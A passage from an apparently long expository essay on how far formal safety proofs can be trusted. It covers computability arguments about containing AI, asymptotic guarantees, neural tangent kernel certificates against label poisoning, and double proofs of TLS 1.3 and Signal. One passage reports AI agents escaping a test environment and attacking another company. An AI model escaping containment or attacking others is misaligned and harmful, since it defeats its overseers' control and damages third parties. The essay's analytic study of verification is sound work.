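Pr(the system becomes unsafe) ≤ *ε*₀ + *ε*₁ + … + *ε*₍H−1₎

The bound does not require independence. Zhong and Zhu state that it is vacuous once the sum exceeds 1, and that a constant positive chance per step gives no guarantee over an infinite horizon.

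Their assumption supports a somewhat better bound. Because each *ε*ₜ applies whatever has happened before, the chance of no breach in *H* steps is at least (1 − *ε*)ᴴ when every *ε*ₜ equals *ε*. Dalrymple and colleagues use the same formula for errors in a world model. If *ε* is one in a million, the risk of a breach over a million steps is at most about 63 percent, even if the steps are not independent. The counter does not contradict this bound because it violates the assumption. After 999,999 steps without a breach, its chance of failing at the next one is 100 percent.

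*ε* is hard to justify. Zhong and Zhu warn against copying it from the failure rate in a single experiment. In their tests, the agent kept to the listed proposals in 428 of 450 runs, and none of those 428 runs had a safety violation. If the agent kept departing from the list at the same rate, 22 in 450 runs, the union bound would exceed 1 after 21 runs and guarantee nothing. No value of *ε* covers a kind of failure that the designers never thought to include. Zhong and Zhu treat such an omission as a specification error.

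A harness can also stay safe forever by doing nothing. When Zhong and Zhu withheld information about the state of the servers, the harness caused no violations in the 428 runs but completed none of the tasks. They therefore prove progress separately, by showing that a task that requires *L* updates takes at most 2*L* steps given full information.

### Computers with unlimited memory

Some researchers argue from the theory of computation that no general method can verify AI safety. The theory uses the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory and running time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program halts. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

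For any program *M*, we can build a second program that simulates *M* and then does something harmful if *M* halts. If the simulation itself is harmless, the second program is unsafe exactly when *M* halts. A checker that could sort all programs into safe and unsafe would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses computability theory to argue that strict containment of a superintelligence is infeasible.

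In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) reply that developers do not have to build arbitrary programs. A feed-forward network always halts because its data passes through a fixed series of layers. If its input has *L* bits, a checker can run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and test every output, which makes the question decidable. An agent that calls a network in a loop might run forever, so they would add a step counter or another mechanism that forces it to stop.

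Guaranteed halting alone does not make safety decidable, however. A program could, on input *x*, simulate *M* for *x* steps and produce a harmful output if *M* has halted by then. This program halts on every input but is unsafe exactly when *M* halts, so deciding whether it is safe still requires deciding whether *M* halts. The reply also needs a limit on the length of the input, or a step limit that is the same for every input, which restricts how much of the input the program can read. Melo and colleagues' network and step counter both have such a limit, but their general claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable is too strong without one.

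A decidable question can still require too much computation to answer. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues call the exhaustive check "decidable, though intractable" and recommend limits nearer to 2⁸⁰ than to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ cases would take a million machines about 38 years, with each machine checking a billion cases per second.

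They also propose a method that avoids searching through the possible inputs. A judge program inspects each output as the system runs and replaces any it rejects with an acceptable one. Someone still has to write a judge that detects harm, and a judge that checks outputs one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that finiteness makes safety decidable only for one fixed system. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the first-order statements that hold in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety across all finite configurations. Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI that can rewrite itself needs this wider guarantee, because its next configuration could be any of them.

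But "all finite configurations" includes ones too large for any computer ever built, so the argument again depends on unlimited size. Designers can fix the available memory, or allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita says such restrictions sacrifice generality, which is fair, although every real computer already has a fixed amount of memory.

### Safety as a claim about every case

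*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) starts from the logical form of a safety claim. A program is safe if no violation occurs for any input and any number of steps. This is a Π₁ statement, a claim about infinitely many cases, each of which a computer can check. One violation refutes it, but no finite number of passed tests proves it. The claim that an exploit exists is a Σ₁ statement, and one working exploit proves it.

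Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

Kang and Kim also prove that a better search for exploits cannot remove the limit. Any search program that stops after a number of attempts it can compute in advance will miss the exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs. As with the hallucination theorems, those might all be programs that nobody will ever encounter.

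They anticipate the objection that real machines are finite. They grant that Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to a machine with *n* bits of memory, because it has at most 2ⁿ states. But they answer that *n* is in the billions for a real machine, so no defender can ever check every state.

This is right about testing, but it replaces a theorem with an estimate of the work required. The contrast between exploits and tests still holds, because a finite list of states too long to finish checking can also contain an exploit. But the impossibility no longer follows, since 2ⁿ measures only the work of checking the states one by one. Kang and Kim themselves recommend proving an invariant, like the braking condition for the car in Teuber and colleagues' work, which covers every state without visiting each. They also stress that undecidability rules out a single procedure for all programs,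 but not a proof that a particular program is safe.

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory needed by the best possible method grows with the size of the problem, and its results also depend on the idealisation. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether any input makes a form of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, give a specified result. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) covers the related problem of deciding whether two transformers always give the same result, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) summarises results on alignment properties.

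| System in the model | Question | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | Does an alignment property hold for every input? | NP-hard | *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* |
| Transformer with fixed-width arithmetic | Does any input give the result? | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard in some cases | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Transformer whose attention selects a single position | Do two networks always agree? | EXPSPACE-complete | *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* |
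| Idealised transformer without fixed-width arithmetic | Does any input give the result? | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| System that can run any program | Does an alignment property hold for every input? | Undecidable | *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* |

The worst-case running time of the NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems provably grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Like Alsmann and colleagues' results on quantized networks, these classifications are asymptotic, so they do not establish how long it would take to verify a particular network.

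### Agents that are optimal in the limit

A theorem about ideal agents shows how little an asymptotic guarantee can promise. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the gap

(best expected future reward from here) − (the agent's expected future reward from here)

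goes to zero with probability 1.

Because the definition covers only reward "from here", an agent that falls into a trap where no action earns reward counts as optimal, since both quantities are zero. The definition also sets no limit on harm before any given time, so an agent could do damage for its first billion steps, start learning only then, and still satisfy it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that the guarantee of asymptotic optimality leads to disaster if no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer cause its own destruction.

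For the proof, suppose that the agent gives up on some course of action after *n* attempts, although the opportunity keeps returning. Another environment behaves exactly like the real one until attempt *n* + 1, and from then on gives the maximum reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart, and it must try again to be optimal in the second. It must therefore try everything infinitely often. If something it tries has at least a 1 percent chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving is at most 37 percent after 100 attempts and below 0.7 percent after 500.

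This theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen, and it might be centuries away, but the theorem is still a good reason not to want the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues note that an agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs may at some point decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. That decision seems sensible, even though it means the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

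An agent called Mentee explores only by letting a mentor choose the action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. Its safety during exploration depends on the mentor's caution, and the performance guarantee still gives no time by which Mentee will match the mentor.

The average chance of catastrophe per step can also go to zero while catastrophe becomes almost certain. Suppose each of *T* steps carries a catastrophe chance of 1/√*T*. Over a million steps, the chance is 0.001 each time, and the probability of surviving them all is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a stronger guarantee for a learner with a mentor: the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses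 the same kind of goal, measured against how well the mentor avoids catastrophe, and makes clear that the total shrinks as the planned horizon *T* grows, not as time passes within one run. Someone who plans to run a system for a million steps still needs the value of the bound at *T* = 1,000,000.

### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer. If the weights are scaled suitably, training barely changes any single weight as the width grows without limit. The trained network then makes the same predictions as a kernel method, which predicts from weighted similarities between a new input and the training examples. This similarity measure is called the neural tangent kernel. Kernel methods are much easier to analyse than networks, so researchers use them to prove claims about networks.

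One such claim concerns attackers who change some training labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker has to flip to change a given prediction. For two classes and a suitable training setting, the infinitely wide network adds up one contribution from each training example and predicts by the sign of the total. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the attacker does best to start with the labels whose contributions most strongly support the prediction. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the total is 9. One flip lowers it to 3 and a second to −3, so the prediction withstands exactly one flip.

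On the CIFAR-10 photographs, this method certifies some predictions against as many as 1,000 flipped labels, or 2 percent of the training data. The certificates are exact only for networks of infinite width. For a network whose narrowest layer has *w* neurons, Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound of O(ln *w*/√*w*) on the difference between its output and that of the infinite-width network, but they don't give the constant. For *w* = 1,000, ln *w*/√*w* is about 0.22, but comparing the bound with the margin of 3 that remains after one flip requires the constant.

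The constant could be large. A bound in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) contains the factor *R*³ᴸ⁺¹, where *L* is the number of layers and *R* limits how far the weights move in training. With three layers, doubling *R* multiplies this factor by 1,024. If the constants were explicit, the bound on the difference in output would serve as an allowance, like Murray's allowance for rounding. A certificate would transfer to the finite network whenever its margin exceeded this allowance, which would have to hold for every set of altered labels the attacker might choose. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) states that explicit error bounds for finite widths "remain scarce".

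Zhu (2026), in *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, gives explicit widths for a different claim, that a two-layer network's training error shrinks exponentially with probability at least 99 percent over its random starting weights. The machine-checked proof requires a width of 2.5 to 5.4 quadrillion neurons for 16 training examples with 8 input values each, and 10 to 55 quadrillion for 32 examples with 16 input values each. With 9 trainable weights per neuron, the smallest of these networks would have more than 22 quadrillion weights.

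Most of this width is needed to keep the kernel nearly constant during training. The other main condition, that the kernel starts close to its theoretical average, needs only 180 to 270 million neurons for 16 examples. Zhu found an estimate that makes the width needed for this kind of closeness 36 to 53 times smaller in that case, but it would not reduce the total width, because keeping the kernel nearly constant requires more neurons.

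The widths are sufficient and may be far from necessary. Ordinary networks fit 16 examples without difficulty, and this theorem does not explain why.

Experiments give mixed results on how closely networks of realistic size match the infinite-width limit. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares networks of width 64 to 512 with the infinite-width kernel and finds that their predictions get closer as the width grows. In *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025) added a layer to a network and updated the kernel to match, but the prediction errors of the two did not change in the same way. They conclude that the equivalence between network and kernel does not hold well in practice.

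Part of the explanation may be that the limit theorem keeps the training set fixed while the width grows. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that performance on new data can differ strongly from the infinite-width prediction when the number of training examples is comparable to the width. A width of 512 may therefore be large for 50 examples but small for 50,000, so a reviewer should check the ratio of width to training examples as well as the width itself.

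### Finding the size at which a theorem applies

Some proofs of limit theorems contain an explicit bound that the stated result leaves out. A checker can go back through such a proof, keep the constants, and insert the values for the deployed system. Other proofs show only that a large enough size exists, so a checker has to find a new argument to get a bound. One example is the proof that two copies of FairBot cooperate once their proof searches are long enough.

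Even without a numerical error bound, the theorem can guide experiments. If it predicts an error proportional to 1/√*w*, quadrupling the width *w* should halve the error, which a developer can test at several widths. A good match makes the limit a more credible guide to the deployed network, but the theorem is still not a guarantee for that network.

Guarantees that weaken with time need an end date instead of a starting size, and a reviewer can compare that date with the planned period of use. Impossibility results need the same scrutiny as reassuring ones, since a result that starts to matter only at 10³⁰ steps is no reason to abandon a system that will run for a million. For any limit theorem in a safety argument, the reviewer should ask at what size it begins to hold and whether the deployed system is that large.

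## How security protocols fared when proved in two models

Cryptographers have been proving protocols secure in two rival models for decades, and attackers have had years afterward to look for mistakes. Cryptography therefore provides the best available evidence of how well the cross-check works.

A security protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that protects two parties from an attacker on the network. One example is TLS, which browsers use to connect securely to websites. Its two main safety claims are secrecy, meaning nobody else can read the data, and authentication, meaning neither party is talking to an impostor.

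### Symbolic and computational models

In the symbolic model, messages are expressions called terms. For example, enc(*K*, *m*) is the message *m* encrypted with the key *K*. The attacker can read, block, replay and alter everything on the network, and can decrypt any message whose key it has. The model assumes perfect encryption, so without *K* the attacker can neither learn anything from enc(*K*, *m*) nor change the message inside.

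In the computational model, a message is a string of bits and the attacker is any program with limited running time. The attacker can guess keys, and each guess at a 128-bit key has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right. A proof shows that any program that breaks the protocol could be turned into one that solves a problem believed to be hard.

The two models can give different results for the same protocol. Suppose a bank encrypts payments by pairing each message bit with a secret random bit and flipping the message bit if the secret bit is 1. In the usual text encoding, the digits 1 and 9 differ in a single bit. An attacker who flips that bit in the encrypted message turns a payment of 1 into 9 without knowing any of the secret bits. The symbolic model rules out this attack. A computational proof would have to assume that the encryption resists alteration, which is false for this scheme.

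The computational model is closer to real cryptography, but its proofs take more work. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi used a different tool for each model in *Verified Models and Reference Implementations for the TLS 1.3 Standard Candidate*. ProVerif, the symbolic tool, searches automatically for a sequence of steps that violates a claim. It may return a proof, a counterexample or no verdict. CryptoVerif, the computational tool, tries to transform the protocol step by step into one that is trivially secure, tracking how much each step could help an attacker. It needs human guidance for anything complicated.

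The tools also prove slightly different claims. For secrecy, ProVerif typically checks whether the attacker can compute a secret, whereas CryptoVerif checks whether the attacker can tell it apart from random bits. An attacker who learned half of a key would break only the second kind of secrecy.

### When a symbolic proof carries over

A transfer theorem, which carries results from one model to the other, would make the second proof unnecessary. *Reconciling two views of cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2002) proved one for an eavesdropper who sees encrypted messages but does not interfere. The paper replaces every part of a message that the eavesdropper cannot decrypt with a blank box. If two messages then look the same, apart from key names, they are symbolically equivalent. The theorem states that no efficient program can tell the bit strings of equivalent messages apart, except with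 negligible probability, if the encryption is strong enough and the messages contain no key cycles.

It is easy to see what "strong enough" has to include. Each pair below looks the same symbolically, so the real encryption must hide the difference:

| One message | An equivalent message | What the encryption must hide |
|---|---|---|
| enc(*K*, 0) | enc(*K*, a whole book) | The length of the text |
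| enc(*K*, 0), enc(*K*, 0) | enc(*K*, 0), enc(*K*, 1) | Whether a text is repeated |
| enc(*K*, 0), enc(*K*, 0) | enc(*K*, 0), enc(*L*, 0) | Whether the keys are the same |

A key cycle occurs when a key encrypts itself, as in enc(*K*, *K*), or when several keys encrypt each other in a loop. Standard definitions of secure encryption do not cover this case. One could change a secure scheme to output the key openly whenever the plaintext equals the key. The scheme would still meet the standard definition, because an attacker who does not know the key cannot ask for its encryption. The symbolic model would still treat the ciphertext as unreadable.

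The dissertation *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Security Protocols* calls the requirement to hide length too strong and removes both restrictions by changing the models. Other researchers have extended the theorem to attackers who interfere with messages, under further conditions. But Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi wrote in 2017 that deriving computational proofs from symbolic ones was still an open problem for real-world protocols. Researchers therefore had to write separate proofs for TLS.

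### What the proofs of TLS 1.3 found before its release

Earlier versions of TLS were repeatedly attacked and patched. When work on version 1.3 began in 2014, its designers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) invited researchers to analyze the drafts before release. Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues (2021), in *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol*, count 29 drafts up to the final standard of August 2018. Members of their team had published computational proofs for several drafts, and the 2021 paper covers the final version.

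*Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, by Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), used a tool called Tamarin to analyze draft 10 of the protocol in the symbolic model. Cremers, Horvat and a larger team later analyzed draft 21 in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3*. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi analyzed draft 18 in both models.

These and related analyses led to several changes:

| Draft | Problem | Response |
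|---|---|---|
| Early drafts | Two flaws in how clients proved their identity when sending data early | Influenced drafts 7 and 13 |
| 10 | An attacker could exploit the combination of pre-shared keys and certificates | Draft 11 prevented it |
| 12 | An attacker could push a connection back to an older version of TLS | Draft 13 added a countermeasure, with a proof |
| 18 | Weak algorithms in TLS 1.2 let an attacker forge signatures for TLS 1.3 | Operators have to disable those algorithms |
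| 21 | A client cannot tell whether the server accepted its certificate | The designers left this to applications |

The problem in draft 18 shows that a symbolic model does not have to treat all cryptography as perfect. Bhargavan and colleagues, for example, modeled a weak hash function as one that gives the same output for every input. This is worse than any hash function in use, but it let ProVerif find attacks that depend on broken algorithms. When TLS 1.2 ran alongside TLS 1.3, ProVerif found two ways to forge signatures. Once the researchers removed the weak algorithms, it proved the expected claims. Their computational proof covers TLS 1.3 in more realistic detail but does not include TLS 1.2.

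Symbolic tools handle many interacting modes particularly well. TLS lets parties resume old sessions, switch keys or ask for a certificate late, and these steps can occur in many orders. Cremers and colleagues note that many manual cryptographic proofs treat each mode separately. Their model covers all the handshake modes together, but it took about three months to build, and a proof could use more than 100 gigabytes of memory. They also assume perfect cryptography and leave out two of the eight properties that the standard lists.

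### The Selfie attack

About eight months after the standard appeared, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack on its mutual authentication with external pre-shared keys, which the two parties agree on outside TLS. A party that receives a message made with the key concludes that the other holder sent it, so neither needs a certificate.

Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key, and each runs both a client and a server. The attack then works as follows:

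1. Alice's client sends a greeting intended for Bob.
2. The attacker intercepts it and sends it back to Alice's own server.
3. Alice's server has the right key, so it gives a valid reply, which the attacker passes to her client.
4. The client checks the reply, finds it correct and concludes that it has reached Bob.

The attacker never learns the key and cannot read the data, so secrecy still holds. But authentication fails because Alice is talking to herself. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS.

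In the blog post *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (nadim.computer, 2019), Kobeissi explained how both proofs of draft 18 had missed the attack. The symbolic analysis accepted a client's authentication to any party that the key belonged to, including the client itself. The computational model, unlike the TLS standard, restricted each key to one client and one server, so Alice's server could not hold the key that her client used.

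The two proofs missed the same attack for different reasons. The symbolic model seems to have permitted the attack, but the specification was too weak, so a stricter definition of authentication would probably have produced a counterexample. The computational model excluded the attack by assumption, so no stricter specification would have revealed it. The choice between treating encryption as perfect and treating messages as bit strings did not affect who was allowed to hold a key.

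Dowling and colleagues changed their computational model after the Selfie attack. Their definition requires that when a client and a server share a mutually authenticated session, each is the party that the other intended to reach. In Selfie, Alice's client intends to reach Bob but shares its session with Alice's own server, which violates the definition. The revised model ties each pre-shared key to fixed roles. If Alice is the client and Bob the server for one key, they use a different key for the opposite roles, so Alice's server cannot answer her client. The theorem is correct, but it applies only to deployments that fix the roles this way.

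Cremers and colleagues include externally agreed keys in their symbolic model of TLS 1.3 draft 21. Their paper does not specify whether one machine may use such a key as both client and server, so it does not explain why their proof missed Selfie. Kobeissi adds that none of the studies Drucker and Gueron cited had modelled this kind of attack or claimed to rule it out.

Kobeissi also argues that Selfie hardly matters in practice, because a client that received its own messages back would usually treat them as corrupt and end the session. This is reasonable for a web browser but less convincing for networks in which every machine is both client and server, which Drucker and Gueron give as a use of pre-shared keys. If Alice asks Bob to store a backup, for instance, her own server might accept the file and report success, leaving her with two copies on the same machine.

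The assumption about key holders also fails if Alice, Bob and Carol all hold the same key. An attacker can then redirect to Carol a greeting that Alice meant for Bob, and Alice will mistake Carol for Bob. *On post-handshake authentication and external PSKs in TLS 1.3* (2020) reports a further vulnerability when more than one pair of parties can hold the same key and they use no other secret.

### Double proofs of Signal and iMessage

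Messaging services have recently changed their protocols because a future quantum computer could break the mathematics behind most current key exchange. An attacker can store encrypted messages today and decrypt them once such a computer exists. Signal's protocol PQXDH therefore adds a post-quantum key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM. The sender uses the receiver's public key to create a new secret and an encrypted copy of it that only the receiver can decrypt.

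*Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the protocol with both ProVerif and CryptoVerif. The team, which included one of Signal's developers, found several weaknesses in the written specification, but choices made in Signal's app prevented attackers from exploiting them.

In one of these attacks, someone swaps the receiver's published keys and their signatures, so the sender mistakes an ordinary key for a post-quantum one and the connection loses its protection against a quantum computer. According to slides by Cryspen (2024), a company involved in the work, ProVerif finds the attack if the two kinds of key can have the same encoding and the sender does not validate them. A symbolic model that gave each kind of key its own type of term would exclude the attack, so the researchers had to explicitly allow one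 kind to be mistaken for the other.

The computational proof needs assumptions that the symbolic one does not. The symbolic analysis treats all the cryptography as ideal, so its theorem depends only on the logic of the protocol, as Beneficial AI Foundation's *Adversary models* explains. It represents a quantum computer by letting the attacker break the older key exchange at some point. The computational proof instead assumes that a specific problem on an elliptic curve is hard, even for an attacker who can check whether a proposed answer is right. Beneficial AI Foundation's *Cryptographic assumptions* states this problem in full.

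The proof for Signal's implementation also required a property called binding, which ties the secret from a key encapsulation mechanism (KEM) to the public key used to create it. The standard definition of a secure KEM does not guarantee binding, so anyone who relies on it in a computational proof has to list it as an assumption. In a symbolic model, they can assume it without noticing, by writing the public key into the term for the secret. The researchers defined the property and proved it for Kyber, the KEM that Signal uses.

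Different researchers proved PQ3, the protocol behind Apple's iMessage, secure in the symbolic and computational models. Linker, Sasse and Basin built a detailed symbolic model and used Tamarin for the proof, which covers the protocol's repeated replacement of keys in conversations of any length but gives no probabilities. *Security analysis of the iMessage PQ3 protocol* (Stebila, 2024) gives a computational proof that relates an attacker's chance of success to the difficulty of the underlying problems. This proof was written by hand and has not been checked by machine.

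### Random oracles

Many computational proofs also idealise hash functions, which are public programs that turn a message of any length into a short string, say 256 bits. These proofs replace the hash function with a random oracle, an imaginary box that returns a random output for each new input and the same output whenever that input is repeated. Everyone can use the box, including the attacker, but nobody can predict its output for a new input.

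In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (1998), Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. One is a signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures. In a simplified version, the signer runs each message as a program, with the message's own text as input. If the output equals the hash of that text, the signer reveals the secret key. Otherwise the signer signs as usual.

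With a random oracle, this almost never happens. A submitted program cannot consult the oracle, so its result matches the oracle's answer with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. After a trillion attempts, the chance of any match is below 2⁻²¹⁶. With a real hash function, the attacker submits the code of the hash function itself. This program outputs the hash of its own text when run on that text, so the signer reveals the key at the first attempt. A better hash function does not help, because its code is also public.

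The usual reply is that nobody would design such a scheme except to make this point. *The Random Oracle Model: A Twenty-Year Retrospective* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015) argues that there is no evidence that needing a random oracle in a proof indicates a real weakness. It also describes protocols whose designers avoided random oracles and introduced weaknesses the originals did not have.

This reply has become somewhat weaker. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard type of system for proving that a computation was done correctly. In such a system, a checker normally asks random questions, which designers often replace with outputs of a hash function. The paper shows how to construct, for any hash function, a computation for which the system accepts a false result. The computation again runs the hash function itself, but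 this time the system was not designed to fail. A random-oracle proof is still useful evidence for a scheme that cannot run an attacker's code, but if the scheme can, a reviewer should look for this kind of self-reference.

### Concrete security and the RSA records

To choose a key length, an operator needs a concrete bound on an attacker's chance of success for a given key length and amount of computation. An asymptotic security theorem does not give this bound, because it describes only what happens as keys get longer.

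The security of the widely used RSA cryptosystem depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026) that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on September 3 with the help of an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on September 19 with another. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

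The work needed to break RSA changed that month at particular key sizes, but it still grows as fast as before, so no asymptotic theorem about RSA became false. A standard formula for the best known factoring method, without its lower-order terms, gives about 30 times as much work for 1,024 bits as for 896, and about a billion times as much for 2,048 bits as for 1,024. An operator with 1,024-bit keys should therefore replace them, but the records don't immediately threaten 2,048-bit keys.

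The proof can also weaken a concrete guarantee. Some proofs involve guessing which sessions an attacker will target, and Dowling and colleagues acknowledge that theirs include such steps. If a proof requires guessing two sessions out of *n*, the attacker's chance of success may be up to *n*² times *ε*, the chance of solving the underlying problem. Suppose a billion users each open about 33,000 sessions, for a total of 2⁴⁵. Then *n*² is 2⁹⁰. For *ε* = 2⁻¹²⁸, the bound is 2⁻³⁸, or about one in 275 billion. For *ε* = 2⁻⁸⁰, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Other researchers have since proved TLS 1.3 secure without this loss, which improved the guarantee without changing the protocol.

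### How often agreement misleads

These cases do not give a failure rate, because researchers write papers about broken proofs but seldom about protocols that have run for years without incident. Calculating a rate would require a list of all protocols proved in two models. Suppose that 5 out of 100 such protocols fail, and that papers discuss all 5 failures but only 5 of the successes. The failure rate among the protocols discussed would then be 50 percent instead of 5 percent.

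Other biases work in the opposite direction. Some attacks remain undiscovered, and a government or criminal group that finds one may keep it secret. Successful cross-checks also leave few traces. When an analysis of TLS 1.3 found a problem, the designers could change the draft, so the final protocol doesn't show how often the models disagreed.

Failures of different protocols are not independent either. In a 2019 message to the IETF TLS mailing list, a researcher pointed out that Selfie resembles an impersonation attack reported in 2014 on the SPEKE protocol, and that the same attack goes back to 2010. If many research teams forget that a machine may talk to itself, ten proved protocols can share one flaw, so counting them as ten separate successes would exaggerate the evidence.

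Past failures suggest where to look for missed attacks. The double proof of TLS 1.3 failed because of an assumption about who may hold a key, which was unrelated to the difference between its two models. In PQXDH, one weakness depended on how keys were encoded, a detail that a symbolic model can easily leave out. A reviewer can start with attacks that earlier proofs missed and check whether each new model allows them. For TLS 1.3, these would have included the reflection attacks known since 2010.

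## Judging whether two proofs are independent

The two proofs of TLS 1.3 missed the same attack even though they used different mathematics, so a reviewer cannot judge whether two proofs are independent by how different they look. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which differences matter, mostly using models from ecology, economics and climate science. The dispute began with Levins's proposal that several false models can together support a true result.

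### From agreement to truth in five steps

Levins's argument has five steps:

1. Several models share a core assumption but simplify in different ways.
2. All of them imply the same result.
3. The result therefore does not come from any one of the simplifications.
4. So it comes from the core assumption.
5. The core assumption is true of the real system, so the result is too.

The core assumption in the predator–prey example is that predators reduce the number of prey and prey increase the number of predators. The result is that a poison harming both species leaves more prey and fewer predators.

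In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than anything about the world. If we know that one of the models is adequate, we can conclude that whatever they all imply is true, but otherwise they may all be wrong.

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model of segregation in cities. People on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The modeller can vary how far each person sees, from the adjacent squares to the whole board. A result that holds at every distance applies to real cities only if at least one of those distances describes them well enough.

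Levins defended the method in *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993). According to *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd, 2015), Levins and his critics were addressing different questions. The critics were asking whether agreement supports a prediction, while Levins had in mind observations and experiments that support the core assumption directly. On this reading, the evidence enters at step 5, and agreement only connects it to the result.

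Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, made that connection more explicit. The modeller finds a result that several models share, looks for a structure they also share, and states that if the structure is present, the result follows, other things being equal. Finally, the modeller looks for conditions under which the structure is present but the result does not follow.

A formal safety claim is conditional on its assumptions, so a second proof doesn't turn it into a fact about the real system, but it can leave fewer assumptions to test. If a braking rule is safe on both dry and wet floors, the robot's builders can spend less time measuring floors and more testing sensors.

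### Do the simplifications produce the result?

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, distinguish substantial assumptions, which describe the causes at work, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives a change in the tractability assumptions, we can be more confident that it follows from the substantial ones.

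For example, in some economic models, firms cluster in one place when transport is cheap enough. Some of these models assume that transport costs rise in proportion to distance, while others assume that a fraction of the goods "melts" on the way, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are false, but there is no prior reason to think they distort the result in the same way. Kuorikoski and colleagues stress that this kind of check does not replace data and helps only if the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

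Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova argued in 2011 that models share too much for their agreement to count as evidence. Modellers replace a few false assumptions and leave the rest, and the replacements usually come from the same set of techniques. In one model of how forests change, an ecologist checked that the result did not depend on new trees instantly replacing dead ones, but did not check the other false assumptions. A well-known theorem in auction theory states that different types of auction bring in the same average revenue. It still holds when many of its assumptions are changed, but it fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent.

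Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that every model has some false assumptions, so confidence has to come in degrees. They also regard the check as the work of a whole community, in which different researchers try different assumptions and some would be glad to show that a rival's result is fragile. But they concede that this work won't help if a field never questions its core assumptions.

The reply is less convincing for safety claims. A company that proves its own system safe twice may have nobody on the project who wants the second proof to fail. The search for a second model can also create agreement. Houkes and colleagues describe an argument that this happened with the predator–prey result. Researchers building models that track individual animals discarded a version that did not show the effect of the poison and moved on to a more sophisticated one that did. Someone who adjusts the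 definitions in a second formalization until the theorem can be proved has not tested the first one. A reviewer should therefore ask for the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

### Models are not witnesses

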